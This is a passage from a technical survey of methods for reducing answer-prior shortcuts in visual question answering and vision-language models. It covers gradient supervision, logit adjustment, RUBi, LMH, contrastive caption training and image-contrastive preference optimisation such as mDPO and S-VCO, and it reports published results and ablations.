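Gradient supervision beat plain training on the edited data in every comparison, by 0.8 to 5.3 points. Most of the improvement on edited photographs and edited reviews came from the edited data, but on photographs with unseen combinations of objects, the edited data added 1.2 points and gradient supervision added another 1.7.

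For photographs, random pairs did no better than the edited data alone, as one would expect if the correct pairing matters. For sentiment, the model did little better than guessing when trained with random pairs. On MultiNLI, a set of sentences from other sources, random pairs added 3.3 points and real pairs added 4.4, so most of that gain doesn't depend on which examples are paired.

The weight of the loss probably explains much of the difference between the results on the two text tasks. Teney and colleagues set it to 20 for sentiment and 0.01 for inference. At 20, forcing the gradient in arbitrary directions is bound to ruin the model, so the collapse with random pairs is weaker evidence for the real pairs than it seems. A fairer control would tune the weight separately for the random pairs. The text models were also very simple, averaging word vectors over at most 32 tokens.

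The results for VQA are less encouraging. Teney and colleagues edited images by masking the regions that people had looked at, which they could do for about 7% of the training examples. They started from a model already tuned for VQA-CP and measured in-domain and shifted accuracy on the same trained model. Adding gradient supervision to the edited data raised shifted accuracy from 46.0% to 46.8% and lowered in-domain accuracy from 63.3% to 62.4%. Accuracy rose 3.2 points on yes/no questions and fell 0.1 points on "other" questions. When they trained UpDn on "other" questions alone, the edited data raised shifted accuracy from 43.3% to 45.0%, and adding gradient supervision lowered it to 44.7%.

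Liang and colleagues compared gradient supervision with their own loss on the same masked copies. With LMH, gradient supervision scored 57.37% on VQA-CP v2, below the 57.74% of the masked copies alone. With UpDn, it scored slightly higher than the masked copies alone, at 40.02% against 39.77%. The drop with LMH came entirely from yes/no questions, where accuracy fell by 3.5 points, while accuracy on "other" questions rose by 0.3. After retraining on VQA v2, LMH with gradient supervision answered only 36.17% of yes/no questions correctly, which is below chance and suggests that the model had learned to favor the wrong default answer. The comparison uses one seed and comes from the developers of a rival method, so it shows only that gradient supervision can combine badly with a correction for the prior.

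### What the losses cost

| Loss | What each example needs | Extra work in training |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | A factual and a counterfactual version | Little beyond CSS, which already runs the model on both |
| Si and colleagues | A copy with a damaged question | One more pass through the model |
| Supervised contrastive | Other examples with the same answer in the batch | Specially assembled batches |
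| DeCoCT | Expert-checked terms and matching image patches | A second pretrained model and three branches |
| Gradient supervision | One close counterpart | Two more backward passes |

Gradient supervision takes the most computation, because the training step has to differentiate the gradient itself. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, as is commonly assumed, a training step grows from the equivalent of three forward passes to seven. The method also needs continuous vectors as inputs, so for text it has to use word vectors instead of the words. DeCoCT takes more human time, because radiologists have to check the terms. Liang and colleagues' loss needs little computation by comparison, and a full training run took about five hours on a single consumer graphics card.

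A loss on the answer scores is the more sensible first choice for a developer who already has close counterparts, because it acts directly on the model's answers. A representation loss makes more sense when retraining the final classifier has shown that the joint vector lacks the evidence. Gradient supervision is hardest to justify for VQA, where it has not yet improved results on "other" questions by more than about a point over training on the same edited data without it. Its better results on photographs and text make it worth trying there, if the developer also trains with random pairs at a weight tuned for them.

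## Combining the loss with a correction for skewed answers

After training with a column comparison, which compares one answer's score on two images, a model can tell a green banana from a yellow one and still answer "yellow" to both, because "yellow" keeps its head start of 2.2 from the 90/10 prior. Correcting for the answer prior removes the head start without changing the evidence, which is enough to get both bananas right in the earlier table of scores. If the model has no evidence, though, the correction only replaces "yellow" with a guess.

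### Reweighting the examples

The simplest correction changes how much each training example counts. Let $P(a\mid c)$ be the share of answer $a$ among training examples with cue $c$, and $K$ the number of answers that occur with that cue. The weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{K\,P(a_i\mid c_i)}$$

gives every answer the same total weight. Each yellow banana then counts 0.56 and each green one 5. A blind model can do no better than even odds, and the average push towards using the colour rises from 0.18 to 0.5. Drawing each green banana nine times as often as each yellow one has the same effect on average.

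In *RUBi*, Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) tried this kind of sampling on the shifted test VQA-CP v2. Balancing the answers within each question type raised their base model's accuracy from 38.46% to 42.11%. Accuracy rose 18.7 points on yes/no questions but fell 2.8 points on "other" questions.

However, the model can still memorise the ten green bananas. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) points out that reweighting does little once a model fits its training data perfectly, because a loss of zero stays zero under any weights.

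### Adding the log prior to the scores

Menon and colleagues change the scores instead, which is called logit adjustment. Their formula uses each answer's frequency in the whole training set. For a skew that depends on the question, the natural version uses the frequency for the cue:

$$L_{\text{adj}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_a(x)+\tau\log P(a\mid c)}}{\sum_b e^{s_b(x)+\tau\log P(b\mid c)}}$$

$\tau$ sets the strength of the correction and is not the temperature of a contrastive loss. At $\tau = 1$, the added terms work like the answer-dependent margins described earlier, so a blind model can fit the 90/10 data without giving the common answer a higher score $s$. At test time, the model answers from $s$ alone.

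The correction also works without retraining. Subtracting $\tau\log P(a\mid c)$ from an ordinary model's scores reduces the lead of "yellow" by 2.2. In the table of scores, "yellow" then leads by 1 on the yellow banana and "green" leads by 1 on the green one, so paired accuracy rises from 0 to 100%. Menon and colleagues suggest tuning $\tau$ on held-out data because neural networks' probabilities are often poorly calibrated. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the training frequencies with the model's average predictions and reports gains of 0.22 to 1.67 points on twelve image classifiers.

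*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that logit adjustment assumes the images for a given answer look the same in training and in use. If all the green bananas in training hung in shops, the correction won't help much with a green banana in a kitchen.

It also does not make the model rely more on the image. The table compares the options for a model that does not yet use the image. The figures are calculated from the formulas and are not experimental results.

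| Training | Head start of "yellow" | Average push towards the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 2.2 | 0.18 |
| Reweighted cross-entropy | 0 | 0.5 |
| Logit adjustment | 0 | 0.18 |
| Column comparison | unchanged | 0.5 |

Logit adjustment and a column comparison therefore complement each other, and a developer can train on $L_{\text{adj}} + \lambda L_{\text{con}}$, where $L_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss and $\lambda$ its weight. The contrastive loss should use the scores $s$ without the log prior. This makes no difference in a column comparison, because the log prior is the same for both images. But in a row comparison, which is between the answers for one image, each answer appears once per pair, so adding the log prior of the skewed data would teach the model to favour "green".

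Correcting twice has the same effect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports 47.2% accuracy with logit adjustment on a skewed version of the CIFAR-100 image dataset, and 45.0% when balanced sampling is added. Accuracy on the rarest classes rose from 26.1% to 31.4%, but accuracy on the most common ones fell from 62.4% to 48.7%. Computing $P(a\mid c)$ from the examples as training presents them, including any counterparts, avoids this. If the counterparts have already made yellow and green equally common, the log prior is the same for both and logit adjustment changes nothing.

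### Training alongside a cue-only model

A cue-only model can replace the frequency table. The developer combines it with the main model during training and removes it at test time, so that training puts less pressure on the main model to learn what the cue-only model has already learned.

RUBi joins the two by multiplication. A question-only branch produces a mask between 0 and 1 for each answer, and the main model's scores become

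$$s'(v,q) = s(v,q) \odot \sigma(m(q))$$

where $m(q)$ is the branch's output, $\sigma$ the sigmoid function and $\odot$ multiplication answer by answer. In an example from Cadene and colleagues, the mask favours "yellow" for a banana question. This lowers the loss on a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and raises it on a green one from 0.69 to 1.20, so training concentrates on the green ones.

RUBi raised its base model's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46% to 47.11%, averaged over five seeds. Yes/no accuracy rose by 25.8 points, while accuracy on "other" questions stayed at 43.2%. When the models were retrained on VQA v2, RUBi lowered accuracy from 63.10% to 61.16%. RUBi multiplies each score by a mask, so a small mask oddly raises a negative score. A mask of 0.1, for example, turns −2 into −0.2. Adding the two outputs would avoid this, but Cadene and colleagues found it worked less well.

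Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, combine probabilities. If $p$ is the main model's distribution over answers and $b$ the cue-only model's, their simplest version, the bias product, trains

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

When $b$ equals the answer prior, this is logit adjustment with $\tau = 1$.

The product can go wrong when the main model can tell that the cue is unreliable. Clark and colleagues showed this with sentence pairs that have three possible labels. They added one marker that usually gave away the label and another that showed whether the first was reliable. When the first marker was unreliable, the label it indicated was right a third of the time, but the main model gave that label a probability of only 22.5% because it had learned to offset what the cue-only model would add.

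Their next version, Learned-Mixin, lets the model decide how far to rely on the cue for each input:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + g(x)\log b), \qquad g(x) = \log(1+e^{w\cdot h(x)})$$

Here $h(x)$ is the main model's last hidden layer and $w$ is a learned vector. The formula keeps $g$ positive. In the marker test, the average probability of the marked label was now 34.5%, close to a third.

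But the model can also set $g$ to zero and learn the prior itself, which defeats the correction. Learned-Mixin +H, usually called LMH, therefore adds a penalty on the entropy $H$ of the cue-only part:

$$R = \beta\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big)$$

Entropy is highest when all answers are equally likely. For the banana question, it is 0.69 at $g=0$, 0.33 at $g=1$ and 0.07 at $g=2$. The penalty keeps $g$ away from zero, but it also rewards values well above 1.

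| Training of UpDn | Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.18 |
| Reweighted by the cue-only model's errors | 40.06 |
| Bias product | 39.93 |
| Learned-Mixin | 48.69 |
| LMH | 52.05 |

Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's weight, $\beta = 0.36$, on the test set, and they acknowledge this as a caveat.

### Corrections that go too far

The bias product and LMH use the same cue-only model, which sees only the question type, yet their results differ by 12 points. Clark and colleagues credit the model's freedom to choose when to trust the cue. The arithmetic suggests another reason. If the main model ignores the image and $g$ is constant, training on the 90/10 bananas leaves it with odds of

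$$\text{yellow} : \text{green} = 9^{\,1-g} : 1$$

The odds are 9:1 without a correction, 1:1 at $g=1$, and 1:9 at $g=2$. Logit adjustment gives the same odds with $\tau$ in place of $g$. Among the VQA-CP training examples that Clark and colleagues print, LMH has a $g$ of 4.32 for a question about the colour of a door and 5.96 for one about a black bear. At such values, a blind model would strongly favour the rarer answer, which would help it on VQA-CP because the priors there are inverted.

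*LPF* (Liang, Hu and Zhu, 2021) provides a clearer test because its method has an explicit setting for the correction's strength. It weights each example by $(1-\alpha)^\gamma$, where $\alpha$ is the probability a question-only model gives the correct answer. For two answers and an accurate question-only model, the odds are again $9^{1-\gamma}:1$, so $\gamma=1$ makes them even and $\gamma=5$ makes them 1:6,561.

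| Training of UpDn | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Other | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.49 | 45.21 | 42.98 | 63.48 |
| LPF, γ = 1 | 51.57 | 87.33 | 43.61 | 62.63 |
| LPF, γ = 5 | 55.34 | 88.61 | 46.57 | 55.01 |

Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 5 gained 3.8 points on the shifted test and lost 7.6 on VQA v2. The large yes/no gain at $\gamma=1$ may also come from overcorrection. If the question-only model overconfidently gives "yellow" a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.9, the weights favour "green" by about 5 to 1. When Liang, Hu and Zhu took $\alpha$ from a table of answer frequencies by question type, overall accuracy rose by only 0.55 points, close to the bias product's gain of 0.75.

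### When a correction lowers accuracy

A correction that exactly cancels the skew in the answers can still make a model worse. Suppose the evidence in the image points to the right colour 80% of the time, whether the banana is yellow or green. The table shows the accuracy of two simple rules.

| Share of yellow bananas in use | Always answer "yellow" | Follow the image alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% |
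| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% |

When 90% of bananas are yellow, a banana that looks green is still yellow 69% of the time (0.18 out of 0.26), so the best answer is always "yellow". Removing the prior therefore lowers accuracy by 10 points on this set, though it raises accuracy by 30 points on a balanced set.

Some images are usually clearer than others, so the best rule uses both the image and how common each answer is. Suppose the image evidence is right 99% of the time on half of the images and 61% on the other half, which again averages 80%. If 90% of the bananas are yellow, following the evidence on the clear images and answering "yellow" on the rest gives 94.5% accuracy. On a balanced set, the same rule gives 74.5%, which is worse than the 80% from following the evidence on every image.

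The right correction thus depends on the answers that the developer expects in use. A model trained with logit adjustment at $\tau=1$ makes this easy to set, because its scores contain no head start. Before answering, the developer adds the log of the expected prior:

$$s_a(x) + \log P_{\text{use}}(a\mid c)$$

*Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes LADE, a method that similarly adjusts scores to the answer distribution of the test data. If the developer doesn't know what distribution to expect, an even prior is the cautious choice. It loses some accuracy when the skew persists, but in the simple example it guarantees 80% accuracy whatever the mix of answers.

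### Two attempts to keep both kinds of accuracy

Si and colleagues attribute the lower in-domain performance of corrections such as LMH to the low weight they give examples with common answers. Their contrastive method, MMBS, uses damaged questions and keeps the common-answer examples in use. The table adds their results on "other" questions to the overall results given earlier.

| Model | VQA-CP v2, all | VQA-CP v2, other | VQA v2, all | VQA v2, other |
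|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.74 | 46.05 | 63.48 | 55.66 |
| UpDn with MMBS | 48.19 | 48.75 | 63.84 | 57.05 |
| LMH | 52.01 | 46.97 | 56.35 | 54.69 |
| LMH with MMBS | 56.44 | 49.67 | 61.87 | 56.95 |

In the table, MMBS improves UpDn on VQA-CP without lowering its score on the other test, but this result depends on shuffling the words of the test questions on VQA-CP only. With normal questions, UpDn with MMBS scored 42.80% on VQA-CP, against 41.06% for Si and colleagues' own run of plain UpDn. To get both figures in the table, a user would have to know in advance whether the prior had shifted.

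LMH with MMBS answers normal questions on both tests, so its result is more convincing. On "other" questions, it beat plain UpDn by 3.6 points on VQA-CP and 1.3 on VQA v2. Exchanging one prior for another would not produce both gains. However, its overall score on VQA v2 was still 1.6 points below UpDn's, and each test used a separately trained model. The contrastive loss on masked copies added only about a quarter of a point to LMH on VQA-CP.

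The multi-margin method of Zhu and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS 2025, sets its three margins as follows:

- The frequency margin is larger for rarer answers, with some random noise so that it doesn't stay fixed.
- The confidence margin uses the scores of two extra branches, one that sees only the question and one that sees only the image.
- The difficulty margin depends on how quickly the model learns an example and how far the correct answer leads.

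The difficulty estimate also sets the weights in the method's contrastive loss. Zhu and colleagues intend the two branches to protect in-domain accuracy and prevent overcorrection. They report an 18.29% improvement for LXMERT. Neither that figure nor the VQA-CP v2 result given earlier shows whether the method kept its in-domain accuracy.

Results for a related method give some reason for doubt. *BayesVQA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, learns a correction to the joint vector that depends on the model's uncertainty. It scores 62.08% on VQA-CP v2 but 60.09% on VQA v2, 3.4 points below plain UpDn.

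VQA-CE allows a fairer comparison because both of its scores come from one trained model. Dancette and colleagues report that plain UpDn scores 63.52% on the full validation set and 33.91% on the counterexamples to common shortcuts. RMLVQA, the margin method of Basu and colleagues, scores 58.05% and 35.01%, about a point higher than UpDn on the counterexamples but more than five points lower overall. BayesVQA scores 61.53% and 33.12%, lower than UpDn on both.

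### A tuning order

In *Enhanced Reasoning via Multimodal LLMs and Collaborative Inference*, Wen, Tan and colleagues (2025) also object to choosing models on the shifted test, so it is better to keep that test for the end and tune on an in-domain selection set and some real counterpart pairs. The order below is a recommendation based on the results so far, and the starting values are rough guides.

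1. **Fix a moderate share of counterparts per batch.** This comes first because it changes the answer prior and therefore the correction. If 10 of every 100 bananas are green and each appears once per pass, complete pairs can fill at most 20% of the examples. A larger share requires repeats or edited images.
2. **Set the correction.** Compute $P(a\mid c)$ from the batches as drawn and start with $\tau=1$ in the logit adjustment.
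3. **Tune the weight of the contrastive loss.** Try 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and take the smallest weight after which paired accuracy stops rising. Si and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as the weight grew, and that the best weight was smaller for LMH than for UpDn. A weight tuned without the correction may therefore be too large with it.
4. **Tune the temperature.** Start at 1 and lower it only if the model separates the easy negatives but not the close counterparts. A lower temperature also magnifies false negatives and changes the size of the gradient, so recheck the neighbouring loss weights.
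5. **Return to the share of counterparts.** Try half and double the first value, recomputing the prior each time. Stop increasing the share when paired accuracy rises on the training pairs but not on the held-out ones.
6. **Set the prior for use.** Add the log of the expected prior to the final scores, which needs no retraining.

Throughout tuning, a setting is unsuitable if it lowers in-domain accuracy by more than the application can tolerate. This drop should be measured after adding the in-domain prior back to the scores, because correcting for skewed answers sacrifices some in-domain accuracy by design.

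### An ablation that separates the causes

A gain from the full method can come from the new balance of answers, the extra examples, the regularising effect of another loss term or the comparison of true counterparts. For a similar reason, Liang, Hu and Zhu's main comparison excludes methods that add data. The added data change the training prior, which makes it hard to tell whether a model still relies on memorised priors. Four training runs can separate the possible causes of a gain from the full method.

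| Run | Training data | Contrastive loss | What it adds to the run before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalanced | Original examples, reweighted to the answer balance of the other runs | None | – |
| Pairs as data | Originals and counterparts | None | The counterparts as ordinary examples |
| Shuffled pairs | Originals and counterparts | Each anchor against another anchor's counterpart | The regularising effect of the loss |
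| Full method | Originals and counterparts | Each anchor against its own counterpart | The correct pairing |

The two answers in each shuffled pair should still differ. The green banana might then be paired with a yellow bus, which the model can reject from the question alone. All four runs need the same number of training steps and the same kind of correction, with the prior recomputed for each. The loss weight also needs to be tuned separately for the shuffled run. Teney and colleagues' tests of gradient supervision included versions of the last three runs but no reweighted baseline.

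Suppose the four runs reach paired accuracies of 30%, 38%, 40% and 47% on held-out photographs. Of the 17 points gained over rebalancing, 8 come from adding the counterparts as training data, 2 from adding any contrastive loss, and 7 from pairing the examples correctly. With only 100 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 7-point gain could be due to chance. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points. These errors don't include variation between random seeds. If the full method does no better than the first run, reweighting achieves as much with fewer resources.

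## Adapting the training to large pretrained models

A developer can tabulate a classifier's answer prior because its answers come from a fixed list and all its training examples are available. Large vision-language models generate their answers as text, and most of their prior comes from pretraining on far more data than a developer can tabulate. The cue is also often different, and may be a familiar subject in the picture instead of the question's opening words. For example, a model that recognises a dog can guess that it has four legs and usually be right.

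Counterparts can still correct such a shortcut, but these models have no list of answer scores for the loss to compare. The loss instead compares similarities in models that match images to captions, log-probabilities of whole answers in models that write text, and the grades that reward models give other models' answers.

### How far current models answer from priors

The most direct tests use pictures where the familiar answer is wrong. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of well-known things, for example adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo. They asked five leading models of the time to count such features. The models made no mistakes on the unaltered pictures but scored 17.05% on the altered ones, where 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version.

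Three other tests have a similar design. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced ViLP, which has three generated pictures for each of 300 questions, one with the expected answer and two with unexpected ones. Without any picture, GPT-4o got 92.33% of the expected answers right and none of the unexpected ones. PriVE-Bench, from *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), compares original pictures with altered ones. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) has 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears.

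| Test | Who answered | Accuracy when the prior is right | Accuracy when the prior is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLP | GPT-4o | 91.0 | 66.2 |
| ViLP | People | 99.7 | 98.3 |
| PriVE-Bench | GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 |
| PriVE-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 |
| CounterCount | Mean of 16 models | 91.6 | 49.5 |
| CounterCount | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 47.5 |
| CounterCount | People | 98.9 | 97.5 |

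Mean paired accuracy on CounterCount was between 41.1% and 49.5%. Poor counting explains few of the errors, since 77% of the wrong answers on altered pictures were the usual number. Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the usual number for 64% to 67% of the pictures with a part removed and 22% to 36% of those with a part added.

These tests might exaggerate the problem because they use unusual images, such as a five-legged puma, but *NaturalBench* (2024) suggests that it also occurs with ordinary pictures. This benchmark has 10,000 human-checked samples and pairs each question with two natural images that have different answers. Models often gave the same answer for both images, and even GPT-4o was 50% to 70% behind people, who scored above 90%.

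Many tests also assume that every model has the same prior. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that models agreed on the expected answer less than 80% of the time and could correctly answer over 15% of the items in older benchmarks with no image. Their test, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about rare but possible scenes. They first give each model the questions without the images and leave out the items it gets right. The prior adherence rate is the share of the remaining items on which the model keeps its answer when given the image.

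GPT-5.5 answered 69.9% of the items correctly and kept its no-image answer on 26.0%. Random guessing among the four options would match that answer 25% of the time, but about 87% of GPT-5.5's wrong answers repeated its no-image answer, compared with the third expected if errors fell evenly on the three wrong options.

In Ma and colleagues' overall results, larger models were mostly better at resisting their priors, although the paper concludes that they were not. Within the InternVL3.5 family, for instance, the rate fell from 51.5% for the smallest model to 30.0% for the largest. Alzahrani and colleagues also found that larger models did better in every open family except Gemma-3, but no model came close to its own accuracy on familiar pictures.

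Results on reasoning are mixed. The main CounterCount results are for models with reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four of them raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points. In tests by Vo and colleagues, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell when it got longer still. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to think step by step raised its adherence rate on ViSiP-Bench from 42.7% to 47.7%.

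The choice of training depends on whether these models fail to encode the evidence or fail to use it. Vo and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the vectors from the models' image encoders, and it got 95.26% of the leg counts right, so the vectors contained the answer, at least for legs. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything in their pictures except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise, and accuracy rose by 4.3 points. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so here the picture itself triggers the prior. A loss that acts on the answers seems to suit this kind of failure better than one that only separates the vectors.

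Showing a model the original and altered pictures together can help even without training. On PriVE-Bench, this improved seven of the eight models, and GPT-5 gained 7.8 points. In ordinary use, however, the model has no altered picture for comparison.

### Training caption matchers on swapped words

CLIP turns an image and a caption into vectors and measures how similar the vectors are. In pretraining, it learns to pick each image's caption out of a large batch. The other captions in the batch usually mention different things, so the model can pick the right one from its words without using their order. "A green banana beside a yellow bowl" and "a yellow banana beside a green bowl" contain the same words, but a batch rarely includes both.

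NegCLIP, a version of CLIP from 2022, adds the missing comparison. For each caption $t_i$, a program swaps words to make a wrong caption $\tilde t_i$, which becomes an extra negative. For image $v_i$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j \left[e^{\mathrm{sim}(v_i,t_j)/\tau} + e^{\mathrm{sim}(v_i,\tilde t_j)/\tau}\right]}$$

A model that ignores word order gives the caption $t_i$ and its swapped version $\tilde t_i$ the same similarity, so its loss can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. Without the swapped captions, its loss could get close to zero.

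This loss compares several captions for one image, so a model can take a shortcut by favoring the more plausible captions, whatever the image shows. Swapping words by rule often produces clumsy or absurd captions, such as a bowl eating a man, which a model can reject without the image. SugarCrepe, a benchmark from 2023, showed that the tests researchers were using to measure progress had the same problem, since models that saw only the text could solve much of them. SugarCrepe replaced the rule-made captions with fluent, plausible ones written by a language model, and on these the gains from training on swapped captions were much smaller.

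Kamath and colleagues (2024) found another side effect. Models trained on swapped captions also tended to reject hard positives, which are reworded captions that still fit the image. Every altered caption in NegCLIP's training is wrong, so a model can reduce the loss by lowering the similarity of any caption that looks altered. When Kamath and colleagues trained a model on both correct and incorrect altered captions, it improved on both. This is similar to adding edited images whose answer stays the same, so that traces of editing no longer predict a new answer.

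Rejecting correct captions is a wider problem, and balanced tests can hide it. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) tested BLIP-2 and FLAVA, two models with a component that decides whether an image and a caption match. These components were right on 62% to 63% of a benchmark's balanced pairs, but on only 54% to 57% of a larger pool of images and captions from the same benchmark. BLIP-2's component rejected 77% to 87% of the retrieved results that people had confirmed as correct. Anyone who trains on swapped captions should therefore measure and separately report how often the model accepts correct captions.

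Some errors on these tests come from how the model combines its scores and can be fixed without training. Winoground has 400 items, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. To pass the group score, a model must choose the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) reports a group score of 9.0% for a small version of CLIP, below the 16.7% that random scores would give. If one image is more similar to both captions, perhaps because its subject is easier to recognise, the model chooses that image both times and fails the item.

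Removing the content that the two candidates share raised the group score to 31.0%. Across five versions of the model family, the same correction added 21 to 27 points. But it did not change the caption choices. The small CLIP chose both captions correctly on 31.0% of the items, compared with 25% by chance. The correction therefore removes an obstacle without adding any understanding of word order. It also needs both candidates at test time.

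### Preference training with the answer fixed

Models that write answers can learn from preferences between two responses. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before the training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For an image $v$, question $q$ and answer $a$, define

$$r(a,v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid v,q)}$$

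This is positive if training has made the answer more likely. With a preferred answer $a$ and a rejected answer $a'$, ordinary DPO uses

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(a,v) - r(a',v)\,]\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. Both answers belong to the same image, so this is a row comparison, and the model can lower the loss by changing its default answer. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), which applies DPO to microscope slides of tissue, makes the same point: the loss can fall even if the model doesn't read the tissue.

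In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training with all the images removed. On MMHalBench, which tests whether models describe things that are not in the picture, the version trained without images did as well as the version trained with them, or slightly better.

Their remedy, mDPO, adds a comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. If $v'$ is an image that fits the answer less well, the loss is

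$$L_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(a,v) - r(a,v')\,]\big)$$

This is a column comparison. mDPO also includes ordinary DPO and an anchor term, $-\log\sigma(\beta\,r(a,v))$, which rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely than it was before training.

### One banana pair worked through

Suppose the frozen model gives "green" a probability of 0.23 for the green banana and 0.04 for the yellow one, with the rest going to "yellow". These are roughly the probabilities of the earlier example model, which answers "yellow" to both. The table shows three ways training could change the model and the losses calculated from the formulas at $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in mDPO. The last column uses the image comparison for the answer "yellow", with the yellow banana as the matching image.

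| Model after training | "Green" on green banana | "Green" on yellow banana | Ordinary DPO, green banana | Image comparison, "green" | Image comparison, "yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Recognises green bananas better | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.598 | 0.640 | 0.649 |
| Surer about yellow bananas only | 0.23 | 0.013 | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.692 |
| Favours "green" more on every image | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.598 | 0.728 | 0.660 |

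Ordinary DPO gives the same loss to the model that recognises green bananas better and the model that merely favours "green". The image comparison for "green" distinguishes these two, but it gives the first model the same loss as the model that has become surer about yellow bananas and still gets the green one wrong. The anchor does distinguish that pair, with a loss of 0.640 for the model that recognises green bananas better and 0.693 for the other. The image comparison for "yellow" also distinguishes them.

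Using both image comparisons has a further advantage. For the model that favours "green" on every image, one loss rises and the other falls by nearly the same amount, so the change of default earns almost nothing. (With the two differences added inside one sigmoid, they would cancel exactly, as in the pairing comparison.)

Comparing images in this way is also open to a theoretical objection. The derivation of DPO includes a term that depends on the input and cancels when both answers belong to the same image. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) points out that the term doesn't cancel when the images differ, and that it then shifts the target by an uncontrolled amount for each example. Adding the second image comparison as a separate loss doesn't remove the shift, because the shifts would cancel only inside a single sigmoid and each loss has its own.

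### Ablations of the image comparison

Wang and colleagues removed the parts of mDPO one at a time. The score runs from 0 to 6, and the last two columns give the percentage of responses with made-up content.

| Training of Bunny | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench, made-up content | Object HalBench, made-up objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53 | 40.3 |
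| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 48 | 34.3 |
| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 |

Adding only the anchor to DPO raised the MMHalBench score by 0.08 points, and adding only the image comparison raised it by 0.22, but adding both raised it by 0.68. The banana table suggests that this is because the anchor keeps the model from learning only to lower the answer's probability on the wrong image.

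Some of the improvement may come from the model describing less of each picture. On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, mDPO cut the share of responses with made-up content from 64.9% to 37.7%, but the share of each picture's objects that the model mentioned also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%. None of these tests repeats the same question with a different correct answer, so they are indirect evidence about shortcuts.

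Symmetrical visual contrastive optimisation (S-VCO), the two-sided method of Wu and colleagues, provides a closer test. It splits each image comparison in two, with the no-image case $\varnothing$ in the middle:

$$L(a,v,v') = -\log\sigma\big(\beta_1[r(a,v)-r(a,\varnothing)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta_2[r(a,\varnothing)-r(a,v')]\big)$$

The first term rewards the model when the matching image makes the answer more likely than no image does. The second rewards it when the contradictory image makes the answer less likely. The full loss adds the same two terms with the images swapped, using the answer that goes with the contradictory image.

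The table shows results for LLaVA-Next-Interleave, a 7-billion-parameter model. The average change covers nine measures from eight benchmarks, including MMVP, the set of image pairs that differ in small details.

| Training | Average change over the base model | MMVP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on both images | −1.96% | 67.7 |
| DPO on the same pairs | +4.70% | 71.3 |
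| mDPO on the same pairs | +4.67% | 70.0 |
| S-VCO, one direction only | +5.98% | 71.7 |
| S-VCO, unfiltered pairs | +6.83% | 71.3 |
| S-VCO | +8.59% | 73.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on both images made the model slightly worse, so the gain comes from comparing them. Sun and colleagues likewise found that edited images helped only when the loss compared them with the originals. Training in both directions scored 2.6 points higher on average than training in one.

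The results are weaker on MMVP, the measure closest to the shortcut. S-VCO gained 4 points there with this model and none with LLaVA-1.5, which stayed at 56.0% even though its average change was +12.17%. Much of these averages comes from large relative gains on measures of made-up content.

Experiments with board games give another reason to train in both directions. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) showed models the final position of a game and asked who had won, under either the usual rules or rules that reverse the outcome. Fourteen models averaged 67.1% accuracy with the usual rules and 52.5% with the reversed ones. Fine-tuning two Qwen2.5-VL models on one set of rules improved their accuracy under those rules but lowered it under the other set. Training them on both sets of rules for two games improved their accuracy under both sets for two games they had not trained on.

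### Choosing the rejected image

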